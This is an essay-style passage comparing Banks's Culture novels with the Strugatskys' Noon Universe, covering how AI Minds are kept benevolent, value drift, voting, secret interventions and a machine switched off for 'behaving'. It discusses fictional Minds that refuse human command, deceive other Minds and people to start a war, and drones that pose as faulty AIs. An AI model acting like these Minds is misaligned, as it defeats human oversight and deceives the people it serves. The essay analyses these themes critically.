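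According to Heath, the Culture won that contest. It attracts people with pleasure and freedom, but it can't easily give them a purpose. Work makes people feel that they matter, but giving up a hobby makes no difference. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), Banks wrote that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless". It meets this need through Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations and often interferes in them for their own good. Heath concludes that the Culture gets its sense of purpose from turning other societies into copies of itself, and exists only to reproduce itself.

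He makes a good case that usefulness is scarce in the Culture and that people have to go abroad to find it, but his conclusion goes too far. People may join the Culture because life there is better, whereas a chain letter does no good to the people who pass it on. Banks also says that Contact tries to avoid turning other civilisations into miniature Cultures, although a character in *Use of Weapons* suspects that this is its aim. And production still mattered in the war in which *Consider Phlebas* is set. The Culture survived its enemies' first attacks by retreating, moving its Orbitals out of the way and building a fleet.

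Contact is also only a small part of the Culture, and most citizens rarely meet one of its ships. Banks says Contact's good works let them feel "vicariously useful", but people may take little comfort from the usefulness of strangers. The man wiping tables may have found a better way to feel useful.

Jacobs calls the Culture's philosophy liberalism on the largest possible scale. People live as they please, and their government, if the Minds count as a government, tries to bring the same freedom to everyone else. Banks had something further left in mind. When Roberts mentioned critics who saw the Culture as an American libertarian ideal, Banks asked which bit of having no money or private property they had missed, and described the Culture's people as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons".

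Damnjanović compares the Culture with six features of communism drawn from Marx and Engels and finds five of them, including the end of private property and compulsory work. The Culture lacks the sixth, that people should live mainly with and for others, because it is extremely individualistic. Jacobs's reading therefore fits how people in the Culture live, while Banks's own description fits its lack of private property. Individualism and the absence of private property are easier to combine where there is plenty, because one person can have a bigger house without taking anything from anyone else.

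Abolishing property leaves open who controls the factories and ships. In *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, a doctoral thesis on the series, Norman argues that the Culture has left capitalism and social classes behind but kept the functions of a state. When Hamin asks whether he could buy a fleet of warships to guard his planet, Gurgeh replies that all the ships are sentient, and that Hamin could try telling one what to do but probably wouldn't get far.

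## What keeps the Culture's Minds benevolent

Like the Culture's ships, the Minds that run its Orbitals do not take orders, and Banks thought this was sensible. He told Conyers (2011), in *In conversation with David Conyers*, that a human captain commanding a ship's AI would be as comical as a flea bossing a human about.

If people can't command the Minds, they have to rely on the Minds' good will. Asimov's robots have built-in Laws, but Banks's 1994 essay on the Culture mentions only several looser safeguards for the Minds. Some might explain why a Mind would be kind in the first place. The others are ways for kind Minds to deal with an unkind one, and would be useless if most Minds were unkind.

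### What Minds want

For nearly all of the Culture's history, existing AIs have designed the new ones. According to Banks, the designers work within very broad limits, but they make every AI want to live, to experience things and to understand them, and to enjoy existing and thinking.

People don't appear on this list. A Mind could satisfy every item on it by doing mathematics forever. The Minds in *Excession* (1996) invent universes with different physical laws and spend their free time there, in what they call Infinite Fun. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series*, asks why such beings would look after people at all, and answers that they resemble people. They have strong emotions, depend on a physical body (usually a ship), and love talk and stories. One ship in *Excession* recalls that getting to know its passengers was a duty that soon grew into a fascination.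 It gossips with other ships about whose careers flourished and whose romances failed. Banks told Conyers that humans give the Minds "a reason to live and something to do".

This explains the Minds' interest in people better than their kindness. Gossips enjoy bad news about others at least as much as good news, and the Affront, a viciously cruel species in the same novel, also have emotions and language.

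Banks also argues that no self-respecting AI would want to fill the galaxy with copies of itself, because a universe with nothing left to discover would be boring. This assumes that somebody has already given the AI a taste for discovery. A machine that cared only about the number of its copies wouldn't be bored, just as Lem's machine didn't tire of arranging discs. Banks partly concedes this when he says that self-copying machines do turn up now and then, probably by accident, and that wiser beings then alter their software a little and make friends with them. In those cases, other AIs protect the galaxy, rather than boredom. A dislike of boredom also wouldn't reliably prevent other kinds of harm, because an AI could find war more interesting than peace.

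### Minds made without a culture

Banks comes closest to explaining the Minds' good will in a passage of *Look to Windward* about how civilisations build AIs. He points out that nobody would want to create a superior intelligence that loathed its makers. AIs usually "reflect the civilisational demeanour of their source species". Some civilisations have tried to remove this influence and build a mind with no cultural bias, known as a perfect AI. Every perfect AI Sublimes, leaving the material universe for good, almost as soon as its makers switch it on. Wrong Questions' *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013) notes that the Culture, almost alone, finds this "almost a personal insult".

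In Banks's universe, a perfect AI is as intelligent as its makers can make it, yet it helps nobody. Intelligence alone therefore doesn't make a mind care about people, and the Minds must have got their concern from the society that built them. Banks told Roberts that Subliming is ultimately selfish and that the Culture puts it off so that it can stay and improve the galaxy, but a perfect AI hasn't inherited that scruple about leaving.

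It is odd that the perfect AIs Sublime, though, because a mind with no values would have no reason to prefer leaving to doing nothing. Either their makers always leave some values in, or Subliming appeals to any mind that understands it. Their leaving is also lucky for everyone else, since they could have stayed and used the galaxy for some purpose of their own.

If values come from the makers, a cruel society would presumably build cruel Minds. A kind society would still have to pass its kindness on accurately, and AIs have been designing AIs for most of the Culture's nine thousand years. If each generation of Minds kept 99 percent of the previous generation's concern for people, 37 percent would be left after a hundred generations. The designers could correct the loss if they noticed it, but they would be comparing the new Minds with themselves, and they would already have drifted. Asimov's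 Machines, the product of ten steps of machine design, raised the same worry.

*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), an essay that deliberately reads the series against Banks's intentions, suggests that the Minds have prevented drift by locking in the values of those present at the Culture's founding. This would also make the founders' mistakes permanent.

### When a Mind goes wrong

Banks admits that a few AIs turn out badly. They can choose a cooperative redesign, a more limited role or supervised exile. The policy is humane, but it depends on most Minds being sound, because other Minds must notice the problem and enforce the choice.

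Minds also have difficulty noticing one another's bad intentions. Thoughts and memories are practically the only private property in the Culture, and reading them without permission is "the ultimate in bad manners". In *Excession*, a ship called the *Grey Area* reads minds anyway to investigate genocide, and other ships shun it and call it Meatfucker. The taboo protects people from the Minds, since a planner that read everyone's thoughts could do far more than Asimov's Multivac did with its questionnaires. But it also covers machines, so Minds have to judge one another mainly by what they say and do. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* observes that Minds cannot or will not inspect each other for bad intentions before one of them acts.

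*Excession* contains a good test of whether the Minds can be trusted without inspection. A mysterious black sphere appears in space, and an informal group of senior Minds, the Interesting Times Gang, takes charge of the Culture's response. Some Minds in the group have secretly manipulated the Affront into stealing a fleet of Culture warships and trying to seize the sphere. They want to give the Culture an excuse for a war to end the Affront's cruelty.

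The plotting Minds want to stop torture, as do most of the Culture's citizens, and they are neither bored nor hateful toward people. The safeguards are meant to catch Minds with bad values, but these Minds may have good ones. They don't have permission for their plot, and they deceive everyone else because they are sure they are right. A kinder Mind might be even more tempted to do this.

Other Minds become suspicious and start to investigate, but not in time to stop the theft. Shaming doesn't help much either, because it works on Minds that disagree with the respected ones, and some of the plotters are among the most respected. A ship that reaches the sphere early is free in theory to examine it as it likes. In practice, according to a passage Damnjanović quotes, it must heed the advice of those who know better. Banks calls this collective responsibility, "also known as sharing the blame".

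### Voting and leaving

Every human and machine in the Culture has one vote. There are trillions of people, so they should be able to outvote the Minds on anything. They have voted on at least one major question, whether to go to war with the Idirans, a religious empire. Each ship and habitat decided separately, and the minority that opposed the war declared itself neutral and split off as the Peace faction. Long after the war, millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals still belonged to it.

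This is good evidence that votes can matter, but voting depends on the Minds at nearly every stage. A Hub, the machine at the centre of an Orbital, usually carries out the decision and monitors the result. People take turns serving, mostly as liaison officers. Banks says that even the most arrogant Minds aboard starships "at least pretend to listen".

If a Hub announced a false voting result, residents could check it by asking a thousand others, chosen at random, how they had voted. They would have to ask face to face, because the Hub also runs the Orbital's communications and library. But a Mind that knows all its residents well would probably find it easier to persuade them than to falsify the count. Voting can inform a Mind that cares what people want, but it can do little to restrain one that doesn't.

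Voting is also slow. Fetlińska cites an estimate that transistors work ten million times faster than brain cells. If Minds outpace human thought by as much, a day of public debate would feel to them like about 27,000 years. In *Excession*, the Minds settle most of the crisis among themselves, and Damnjanović remarks that the novel somewhat undermines the idea that everyone affected gets a vote.

People who dislike a decision can leave. Whole habitats can leave too, as the Peace faction did, but they take their Minds with them and so remain under machine rule. A person who wants to escape the Minds altogether has to join another civilisation and give up the Culture's technology. Contact supervises the move to make sure the newcomer doesn't start with too great an advantage, and it may interfere later. Departures could still show a Mind that something was wrong, for example if a million people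 left its Orbital in a year, but only if the Mind wanted to know.

### Special Circumstances

Contact gives its dirtiest jobs to a branch called Special Circumstances, which spies, bribes, blackmails and occasionally kills to improve other societies. One of Banks's characters calls the name the Culture's euphemism for dirty tricks. The Strugatskys' Progressors do similar work for communist Earth.

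In *The Player of Games*, Special Circumstances tricks Gurgeh, a citizen of the Culture. Gurgeh cheats in a game against a young girl with the help of Mawhrin-Skel, a drone, or small intelligent robot. The drone then threatens to expose him unless he gets it readmitted to Special Circumstances, which had rejected it. Gurgeh therefore accepts a mission from Contact to the empire of Azad, where people compete for office by playing a very complicated game and the winner becomes emperor. He thinks he is going there to play, but Special Circumstances expects his success to help bring down the empire.

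Another drone, Flere-Imsaho, looks after Gurgeh there. When he starts to change after months of speaking the local language, the drone becomes concerned and gets him to speak Marain again. Minds designed Marain, the Culture's language, to encourage its speakers to think in certain ways. In The New Atlantis, Jacobs notes that Gurgeh begins to play the game "as the Culture", with power spread across the board instead of concentrated at the top, only after he returns to Marain.

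On the last page of *The Player of Games*, Flere-Imsaho and Mawhrin-Skel turn out to be the same drone. Special Circumstances seems to have arranged the blackmail of Gurgeh, who never finds out. The scheme worked because he was afraid of disgrace, the same fear the Culture uses to enforce its manners. Mawhrin-Skel was evidently only posing as an AI that had turned out badly, refused redesign and accepted a lesser role. The *Sleeper Service*, a ship in *Excession*, also passes for a harmless eccentric while secretly building a war fleet. An ordinary citizen can't tell whether the policy for dealing with faulty machines works, because some of the machines that seem faulty are agents.

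A reader commenting on *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* defends the plan against Azad by arguing that an invasion would probably have killed far more people. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why Special Circumstances couldn't have asked Gurgeh honestly.

### Who checks the figures

The Culture's general defence of its interference is statistical. Banks told Roberts that the Culture had to be able to prove, not just assert, that it was generally doing the right thing. He told Conyers that anyone who doubts this will receive an overwhelming quantity of impeccably controlled statistics. Contact leaves some societies alone, including Earth, as a control group.

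Comparing similar planets with and without interference is the right way to find out whether interference works. But Contact chooses the planets, defines success, and collects and analyzes the data. It also keeps many of its operations secret, so nobody outside can be sure that the list of operations is complete.

The history of the Chelgrians, in *Look to Windward*, shows that how well the Culture's interventions seem to work depends on how success is measured. The Culture secretly manipulated Chelgrian politics to get a low-caste candidate elected, hoping to end a brutal caste system. The lower castes gained control of the army and took revenge, and five billion people died. If 99 interventions each saved ten million lives and the hundredth caused five billion deaths, Contact could truthfully report a success rate of 99 percent, even though the hundred interventions together had caused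 four billion more deaths than they prevented.

The frequency of rare disasters is also hard to estimate. If one intervention in a thousand goes this badly, there is a 37 percent chance that a thousand interventions will include no disasters. Contact could therefore have an honest record of uninterrupted success and still badly underestimate the danger.

Roberts asked Banks whether the Chelgrian war meant that the statistical approach was fundamentally flawed. Banks thought it only proved that nobody gets it right every time. He said the Culture had admitted its mistake and "that lesson goes into the statistics and changes them", making later interventions more cautious. This is a form of correction, and more than Asimov's Machines offered anyone. But the Chelgrians couldn't demand it, and the people who caused the disaster decide what the lesson is. A Chelgrian character complains that nobody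 in the Culture has even suggested disbanding Contact or reining in Special Circumstances. Banks did mention boards of inquiry to Conyers, but he described Minds referring ruefully to the damning report on the last bit of trickery while taking part in the latest one.

The Peace faction might make a better auditor. It has the technology to observe the same planets and no reputation to protect, though it would be biased against force. It would need Contact's raw records, including those of failures, and a definition of success that both sides agreed on beforehand. Ordinary citizens could vote for such an audit, but they would need Minds' help to understand the results.

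Jacobs also points out that a Mind can run an Orbital of thirty billion people smoothly, yet the Minds failed to foresee how the Chelgrians would react on Chel. Jacobs suspects that they are good at predicting people who speak their language and use their drugs, and much worse at predicting anyone else. If so, their success at home is weak evidence that they should be trusted abroad. Jacobs is more troubled by the end of the novel, where the Culture sends a weapon in the form of a Chelgrian woman to kill one of its enemies. She does it with elaborate cruelty, apparently without witnesses. Perhaps the Culture means it as a warning to whoever finds out, but Jacobs wonders whether some of the Minds have become sadistic.

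Some of Special Circumstances' human agents also have doubts. In *Use of Weapons*, the agent Diziet Sma tells a new recruit, "We think we're right; we even think we can prove it", and then admits they can never be sure.

### A Mind with a conscience

The Mind that runs Masaq', the Orbital in *Look to Windward*, feels guilty about people it killed eight hundred years earlier. As a ship's Mind in the Idiran War, it destroyed Orbitals to keep them from the enemy, killing people who had refused to leave. Jacobs overlooks these deaths in saying that no Mind ever harms a person. The Mind also lost its twin, another Mind. When the light of a star that exploded in the war reaches Masaq', the Mind ends its own life. It dies with Quilan, a Chelgrian who has come to destroy it and kill billions of the Orbital's people in revenge. It had discovered his plot, made sure that nobody else would be hurt,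 and chosen a successor.

The Mind's guilt is better evidence of good will than any safeguard Banks lists. A machine that only pretended to care would have no reason to grieve for eight centuries over people nobody blamed it for killing. But its makers had designed it to want to live and to enjoy existence, and in the end it did neither. If experience can destroy such a basic desire, it might destroy concern for people too. This Mind's concern for people outlasted its desire to live, but another Mind's might not.

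Wrong Questions reads the suicide as an indictment of the Culture's people. In this reading, they want to feel useful, so the Minds interfere in other societies on their behalf. The Minds then have to live with the results, which they understand and remember far better than any human could. This fits the intervention on Chel better than it fits the Idiran War, which this Mind mostly regrets. Still, people voted for that war, and most of them died long before its light reached Masaq'.

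### Passengers, pets and parasites

Banks wrote in 1994 that starships don't need people, whose status aboard is somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites". He had included a harsher version of this idea in his first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas*. Its hero, Horza, fights for the Idirans although he doesn't share their religion, because they are at least living creatures. In a speech quoted in Reactor's *The Culture Reread*, he tells a Culture agent, "You're ruled by your machines. You're an evolutionary dead end."

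Horza also expects the machines to turn on people eventually. SelfAwarePatterns' *A reread of Consider Phlebas* (2025) notes that he is blind to the Idirans' atrocities and treats even a drone that saves his life as just a mechanism. Helpful behaviour couldn't change his mind, since a treacherous machine would also be helpful until it was strong enough to attack. But the Minds have been strong enough for thousands of years. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* suggests that one bad Mind might behave well for fear of the rest, but this can't explain why the majority behave well. Their long record is a good reason to think Horza is wrong about treachery.

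His other charge, that people no longer run their own society, could be true without any treachery, and Banks more or less concedes it. In a passage quoted in SuperSummary's *Consider Phlebas*, he writes that the Culture bet on machines because they were better at being rational, which left people free for what really mattered, such as "sports, games, romance, studying dead languages".

*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* argues that people in the Culture are closer to pets than to independent agents, and that the Minds must be controlling them more than anyone admits. One piece of evidence is the birth rate. If one person in a billion, or thirty thousand people in all, had ten children, and every descendant did the same, there would be thirty trillion descendants after nine generations, as many as the Culture's whole population. Since nothing like this has happened, the essay concludes that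 something prevents it. The cause could be genetic engineering or propaganda, but it could also be that children don't always want what their parents wanted, especially over nine generations.

Another commenter on the essay accepts the loss of power, arguing that if his life depended on beating a chess champion, he would rather let a computer choose the moves. That is sensible in chess, where the player wants checkmate and the computer is programmed to pursue it. But the Minds also influence what people want, through language and education, and they decide what the Culture tries to achieve in its dealings with other civilisations.

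Unlike pets, people in the Culture vote on wars and can leave and take their home with them. They can also tell a Mind to stop listening to them, and Jacobs thinks the Minds generally comply. Banks told Roberts that technology in the Culture is absolutely at people's command, though he meant unthinking machines, not the Minds. Hardly anyone stops people there from doing what they like, but they have no way to stop the Minds, so their freedom lasts only as long as the Minds want it to.

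The *Sleeper Service*, a ship whose Mind is fond of a human named Dajeil, arranges a reunion for her without asking whether she wants it. The ship blames itself for the end of her love affair with another human, Genar-Hofoen, and she has lived aboard it in seclusion for forty years. When other Minds need its help with the black sphere, it makes them deliver Genar-Hofoen in return. Dajeil says she doesn't want to see him. "But I brought him all this way!" cries the ship's human-shaped avatar, hugging its knees.

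## Human planners and Progressors in the Noon Universe

The Soviet brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky imagined an Earth almost as comfortable as the Culture but run by people rather than Minds. The Noon Universe takes its name from *Noon: 22nd Century* (1962), a book of linked stories, and the brothers set nearly a dozen works in it, the last in 1985. Machines grow the food and do the heavy work, and a Delivery Line brings people whatever they order for free. There is no state. A World Council made up mostly of teachers and doctors settles the largest questions, and councils of specialists deal with the rest.

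The brothers reveal very little about how anyone plans production. In "The Puzzle of the Hind Foot", scientists have a giant computer that can reconstruct past events from the traces they left, and for fun they use it to design a seven-legged ram. Nobody uses it to plan the economy. In a 1962 talk, the brothers said that science and industry could already meet everyone's material needs, and that unfair distribution was the main obstacle. But they thought the people of the future would need the right upbringing as well as plenty.

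### Raising honest people

Bogdanov's Martians work because mature people need to, but he doesn't explain how people come to feel that need. The Strugatskys tried to. In the Noon Universe, professional Teachers bring up children in boarding schools, away from their families. Boris eventually called this the High Theory of Upbringing, though neither brother worked out the theory. According to the encyclopedia article *Strugatsky's high theory of upbringing*, Arkady had the idea by 1948, when he considered family upbringing "unacceptably random" and wanted to send children away at five. Boris, answering readers' questions half a century later, put the age at one.

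A Teacher has a small group of pupils, knows how they spend their time, and looks for each child's main talent. He also tries to stop parents from handing on the worst of their experience. If he succeeds, his pupils grow up to enjoy creative work more than anything else.

Such people would make a planner's job much easier, because they would work without wages and tell the truth. At Anyudin, the school in the story "Malefactors", pupils think lying to a Teacher is the worst thing they can do, because anyone who lies to a Teacher will lie to everybody. Factory managers brought up at Anyudin would presumably have given Mokhov, the Gosplan official in *Red Plenty*, the honest figures he never got.

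The brothers never explained where Earth would find enough Teachers. A character in one of their novels mentions six billion children. If each Teacher had ten pupils, Earth would need 600 million Teachers, all psychologists as well as experts in every school subject. Someone would also have to raise the Teachers, and any fault in the first generation could spread to everyone.

In "Malefactors", four boys plan to run away to Venus. Their Teacher, Tenin, finds out at the last minute. He doesn't want to forbid the escape, so he delays them by setting them against one another. The critic Natalya Mamayeva complains that a Teacher like this moves children like chess pieces, and the writer Karen Nalbandyan asks whether you would give your child to him. Tenin wants what is best for the boys and spares them the shame of being caught, but he manages them in secret. Some graduates of Earth's schools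 go on to manage whole planets in the same way.

### Energy and ulmotrons on Rainbow

*Far Rainbow* (Strugatsky and Strugatsky, 1963) takes place on a planet that physicists use as a laboratory for trying to move matter instantly from place to place. Each attempt throws up fountains of burning matter at the poles and starts a Wave that kills everything it reaches.

The physicists have enough to eat but not enough equipment. They used two million megawatt-hours last year, have already used fifteen million this year, and have applied for sixty million more. They also need six hundred ulmotrons, delicate devices that have to be assembled by hand, and the starship *Tariel* has brought a hundred. The planet's director, Matvei, and his energy planner, Kaneko, ask a computer for the best strategy, but Matvei jokes that it only throws up its hands. The brothers don't explain why, but a computer can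 rank experiments only if somebody has decided what each is worth, and the physicists are fighting over that.

Then Kaneko comes in with thorns in his hair and resigns. Two researchers have run a hidden cable through the bushes and taken two days' energy in advance. He complains that the computer is meant for honest people, and that he knows of no subroutine that allows for those two.

Researchers are queuing at the spaceport for the ulmotrons. The planet's Council has approved a list of who gets them, but there is a second list for people who get them outside the first, and one man is eighth on it. Several researchers have tried to board the ship by pretending to be its captain or navigator. The real captain, Leonid Gorbovsky, can't reach his ship because everybody takes him for another impostor. One of the failed impostors, an old physicist called Alpa, says he has never lied before and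 hates it.

Alpa thinks ulmotrons are in short supply because science gives most support to the problem that produces the most new ideas. Suppose a problem needs one unit of equipment and leads to ten more problems. Each of these goes deeper into matter and needs ten units, so together they need a hundred. The next round needs ten thousand, and the one after that a million. A younger man, Banin, blames the economists, who he says should have had schools train more equipment builders twenty years ago. Alpa doubts anyone can plan such a process, because there may always be more ideas than ulmotrons.

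The Culture avoids this problem because its people's tastes are fairly stable. The Strugatskys wanted people whose curiosity would never be satisfied, and thought this would keep civilization from stagnating. On Rainbow, however, people need equipment to pursue their curiosity, so the Teachers worsen the shortage when they do their job well.

Alpa is troubled that billions of people paint and write poetry while science is short of workers. Gorbovsky finishes his thought, saying that somebody could take away their brushes, send them to training camps and make them build equipment. Alpa agrees that this is nonsense and says the idea frightens him. Another man recalls a proposal to give science part of the energy in Earth's Abundance Fund, under the slogan that scientists were ready to go hungry. Yamakawa had answered that six billion children were not ready to go hungry. In linear programming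 terms, he treated the children's needs as a constraint on any plan, so no gain in knowledge could outweigh them.

Later that day, a new kind of Wave threatens the whole planet, and the *Tariel* has room for only a small part of its population. It could take the leading physicists or their records, but Gorbovsky gives the places to the children and stays behind. (He is alive in later books, without explanation.) That morning, people had tried to cheat one another out of ulmotrons because each could believe that their own experiment deserved one most. Most of them accept Gorbovsky's decision calmly, since hardly any believe that their experiment deserves a place on the ship more than a child does.

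### The Massachusetts machine

Gorbovsky tells the would-be captains about the Massachusetts machine. Half a century earlier, engineers in Massachusetts had switched on the most complex computer in history. After exactly four minutes they switched it off, cut its power, cemented up all its inputs and outputs, mined it, and surrounded it with barbed wire. When Banin asks what happened, Gorbovsky says that the machine "began to behave", and admits that he doesn't understand this either. One of its makers had told him only that it was frightening.

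Unlike Sledge, the inventor of Williamson's humanoids, these engineers noticed a problem while they could still switch their machine off. But they stopped it so soon that nobody in the novel can say whether it was dangerous or merely strange. Gorbovsky is still uneasy because the machine exists and only a Council ban, which the Council could lift, keeps it off. Banin isn't interested, and Alpa remarks that every age has its own evil wizards and ghosts.

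Alpa is more worried about the Wave. The physicists set one off every week but hardly study it, because it doesn't help with their main problem. He hopes it won't turn out to be another Massachusetts machine, this time one that can't be switched off, but within hours it does.

The Strugatskys' later robots obey some people over others. In *The Guy from the Underworld*, a robot tells Gag, a young soldier from another planet, that it will obey his host from Earth, Kornei, if the two give it conflicting orders, because Kornei sees, knows, understands and can do more. Taran (2011), in *The Vanishing Atlantis of the Strugatsky Brothers*, connects this with the rule that status in the Noon Universe supposedly depends on wisdom and responsibility. The robot's test favours people from Earth, whereas Asimov's George robots used a similar test and ended up choosing each other.

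### A god with orders not to interfere

In *Hard to Be a God* (1964), communist Earth tries to help a planet that is still in its Middle Ages. Earth's Institute of Experimental History has sent agents to live there as natives. The Strugatsky brothers later called such agents Progressors. One agent, Anton, poses as the nobleman Rumata in the kingdom of Arkanar. He is allowed to observe but not to kill or take power. The Institute's Basic Theory of Feudalism predicts slow, steady progress.

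But Anton sees that the minister Don Reba has organised storm troopers who hunt down scholars, poets and anyone else who can read. His colleagues trust the theory and tell him to be patient. Like Hayek's shipper, Anton knows something about one place that a general theory leaves out, but he can't persuade the people who rely on the theory.

The case for intervening is that people are dying and Earth could stop it. Anton smuggles out a few scholars, but other agents have tried to do more. Karl Rosenblum, a historian of peasant wars, led a peasant revolt and captured two cities. An arrow to the back of the head killed him while he was trying to stop the looting. When the rebel leader Arata begs for Earth's weapons, Anton refuses because he expects Arata's followers to become the next lords.

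Anton's best discussion of the problem is with Budach, a doctor he has rescued. He asks Budach what he would advise a god to do, and replies to the advice as the god would.

1. Budach would give people all the food, clothing and shelter they need. Anton replies that the strong would take it from the weak.
2. Budach would punish the cruel. Then the strongest of the weak would replace them and become cruel in turn.
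3. Budach would give people everything and stop them from robbing one another. Then they would forget how to work, and the god would have to feed them for ever, like pets.
4. Budach would make people love work and knowledge above all else. Anton could do that, but asks whether it is right to take away humanity's history and replace it with a different humanity.

Budach finally asks the god to leave people alone and let them go their own way. Anton says he can't, because his heart is full of pity.

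The fourth suggestion is what Teachers do for children on Earth. Anton's colleagues have considered doing the same to the people of Arkanar by mass hypnosis from orbit. The result might be similar, but pupils at Anyudin can argue with their Teacher, while people under hypnosis couldn't object even if Earth had chosen the wrong values for them.

Soldiers of a religious order, which Reba has helped into power, kill Anton's girlfriend. Anton fights his way to the palace, killing many people, and then kills Reba. His colleagues take him home. Suvin (1990), in *On the Strugatsky Brothers*, concludes that outsiders can't free a people "without introducing a new benevolent dictatorship", and that the agents are morally obliged to act but historically powerless. Arkanar is a poor test of this, because Earth never carries out a planned intervention there. It sends in people who care, forbids them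 to do much, and leaves them there until one of them loses control.

### The towers of Saraksh

In *The Inhabited Island* (1969), a government on the planet Saraksh uses something like mass hypnosis. Towers all over the country broadcast radiation that stops people from thinking critically, and twice a day a stronger dose makes most of them ecstatically patriotic. A minority get unbearable headaches instead. The rulers belong to this minority but persecute the rest of it as degenerates. Taran describes how the army's Legion tests a recruit by watching whether he sings patriotic songs during the radiation or writhes in pain.

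Maxim Kammerer, a cheerful young man from Earth, crashes there. The radiation doesn't affect him, and when he finds out what the towers do, he sets out to destroy the centre that controls them. After he succeeds, Strannik, one of the country's most feared officials, catches him and starts shouting in German. Strannik is Rudolf Sikorski, also from Earth, and he has been working inside the government on a slow plan to save the country.

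Sikorski asks Maxim whether he knows about the inflation, or even what inflation is. He warns that famine is coming, that nobody has stored enough grain or medicine, and that sudden withdrawal from the radiation will cause schizophrenia in a fifth of cases. Maxim hadn't thought about any of this, but he answers that as long as he is alive, nobody will build another such centre, even with the best intentions.

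Both men have a point. Maxim freed millions of people from a device that made consent impossible, but he did it without finding out what would happen to them next. Sikorski had found out, but his plan left the towers running, and nobody on Saraksh could question it because hardly anyone knew about it. Sikorski's secrecy kept Maxim from knowing too, so the two men wrecked each other's work even though both meant well and came from the same planet.

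### When Earth is the backward planet

In the next two books, Earth's officials suspect that a more advanced civilisation, which they call the Wanderers, is doing to them what they do to others. Nobody has met a Wanderer, but the Wanderers have left objects on many planets.

*Beetle in the Anthill* (1979) concerns thirteen human embryos that explorers found in a container, apparently the work of the Wanderers. The World Council allowed the children to be born, but feared they might carry a hidden programme to harm Earth. It kept their origin secret from them and steered them into careers on other planets. Lev Abalkin, one of the thirteen, had a gift for working with animals, which his Teacher recognised, as the High Theory of Upbringing requires. Officials made him a Progressor instead.

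Abalkin returns to Earth without permission and starts asking questions about himself. Sikorski now runs COMCON-2, the commission that protects Earth from unknown dangers. He shoots Abalkin as Abalkin reaches for an object that may be part of the programme. The reader never learns whether the programme existed. Sikorski thinks people will forgive his office for being superstitious, but not for underestimating a danger.

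Sikorski could defend the killing with arithmetic. If there is one chance in a thousand that Abalkin will cause ten billion deaths, killing him saves ten million lives on average. But Sikorski can't tell whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. At one in a trillion, killing him saves a hundredth of a life on average, which is less than the one life it takes. Sikorski's rule would justify almost anything against anyone he can't rule out as a threat. Taran points out that because the World Council and COMCON-2 claim to act out of humanity, only Isaac Bromberg, a solitary seeker after truth, recognises their decisions as repressive.

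In *The Time Wanderers* (1985), Maxim works for COMCON-2 too, and one of his investigators, Toivo Glumov, believes that the Wanderers are already acting as Progressors on Earth. His wife, Asya, doesn't see why anyone should mind, because good is always good. Glumov, who was a Progressor himself for three years, tells her that he brought people nothing but good and that they hated him for it. He thinks they were right, because he was a god who had come without asking and started to do good. He fears that the Wanderers will do Earth good as they understand it, not that they will harm it.

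Gurgeh never finds out who set up his blackmail, and Asimov's Byerley has only Calvin's guess about what the Machines are doing. Glumov has the advantage of having been a Progressor himself, so he looks for things he would have done in the Wanderers' place. The method is sensible, but almost any strange event fits it, including harmless monsters frightening people out of a village and expectant mothers refusing a routine treatment for newborns. Glumov can treat any evidence he finds as the Wanderers' work, but finding none wouldn't rule them out, because they may be better at the job than he was.

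Glumov is half right. Somebody is secretly testing people and recruiting some of them, but the recruiters come from Earth. A tiny minority of humans have a hidden capacity that can turn them into beings far beyond the rest. Those who have already changed call themselves Ludens, and they find the same capacity in Glumov. He resists at first but later becomes one of them, and his wife and old friends lose him. Most Ludens leave Earth and, like the Culture's perfect AIs, take little further interest in those they left behind. Glumov had feared a superior planner who would never leave people alone, but most of these superior beings don't want to manage humanity.

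### Readers, reformers and doubts

Suvin calls humane, utopian values the Strugatskys' "fixed Polar Star", even in the novels where those values lose. The encyclopedia article *Arkady and Boris Strugatsky* describes a darker development, in which their communism comes to depend on permanent expansion into space and on social control, and humanity splits into unequal groups that don't all deserve the bright future. The books support both views. Ordinary people on Earth live freely and do work they love, while a few officials decide in secret who may become a zoologist. A citizen who never attracts COMCON-2's attention could live a long, happy life there without seeing anything that contradicts Suvin's view.

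Other Russian writers have attacked the boarding schools more than the secret police. In Sergei Lukyanenko's *Stars Are Cold Toys*, a civilisation raised by Mentors forces its idea of friendship on everyone it meets. Boris called this a witty attempt to show the Strugatskys' world as if it had been built by Anton Makarenko, a Soviet educator who raised fighters for the revolution. Vladislav Krapivin, who wrote for children, argued with Arkady about replacing parents. The critic Dmitry Bykov objects that the brothers' good people are nearly always products of war or disaster, and that the books have no other way of making them. If he is right, the Teachers are much less important than the theory suggests.

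Soviet readers loved these books. According to Suvin, *Hard to Be a God* was the most popular work of science fiction in the country, and Taran reports that the cosmonaut Georgy Grechko took it into space. Von Geldern, in *Strugatsky Brothers*, sees Soviet science fiction of the 1970s as a different sort of dissidence. Anton's troubles were familiar to educated people who wanted to improve their country but had no power to. Tereshchenko (2024), in *Tropes of Alterity in Soviet and Polish Science Fiction*, interprets the Progressor as representing the intelligentsia's relations with power and the masses. He also argues that science fiction gave dissidents and Communist Party officials some of the vocabulary they used during Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. This shared vocabulary suggests that reformers read these novels, but it is weaker evidence that the novels changed their policies.

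Arkady Strugatsky's daughter Maria married Yegor Gaidar, the economist who freed most Russian prices in January 1992, less than three months after Arkady's death. The marriage doesn't show that the novels influenced Gaidar, and his reform moved Russia towards markets, which the Noon Universe doesn't have. Prices rose about twenty-six-fold in 1992, so Sikorski's question about inflation would have been relevant to Gaidar's reform.

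By then, the brothers had lost much of their own confidence. In *The Ugly Swans*, which they wrote in 1967, children abandon their parents for strange teachers from the future, because existing education can't improve humanity. In *Burdened with Evil* (1988), their last novel together, one great Teacher can't save a society through knowledge and conviction alone, but can't give up trying. The brothers also stopped believing that people had to renounce private property to become the people of the future.

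Boris went further in a novel he published alone in 2003, in which no one can change the course of history. According to *Strugatsky's high theory of upbringing*, he believed late in life that the Noon Universe will stay unreal until people learn to deal with the monkey inside them, perhaps by putting it to sleep, deceiving it or distracting it. Tenin did roughly this with the boys who wanted to go to Venus.

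## The calculation debate in science fiction after the Cold War

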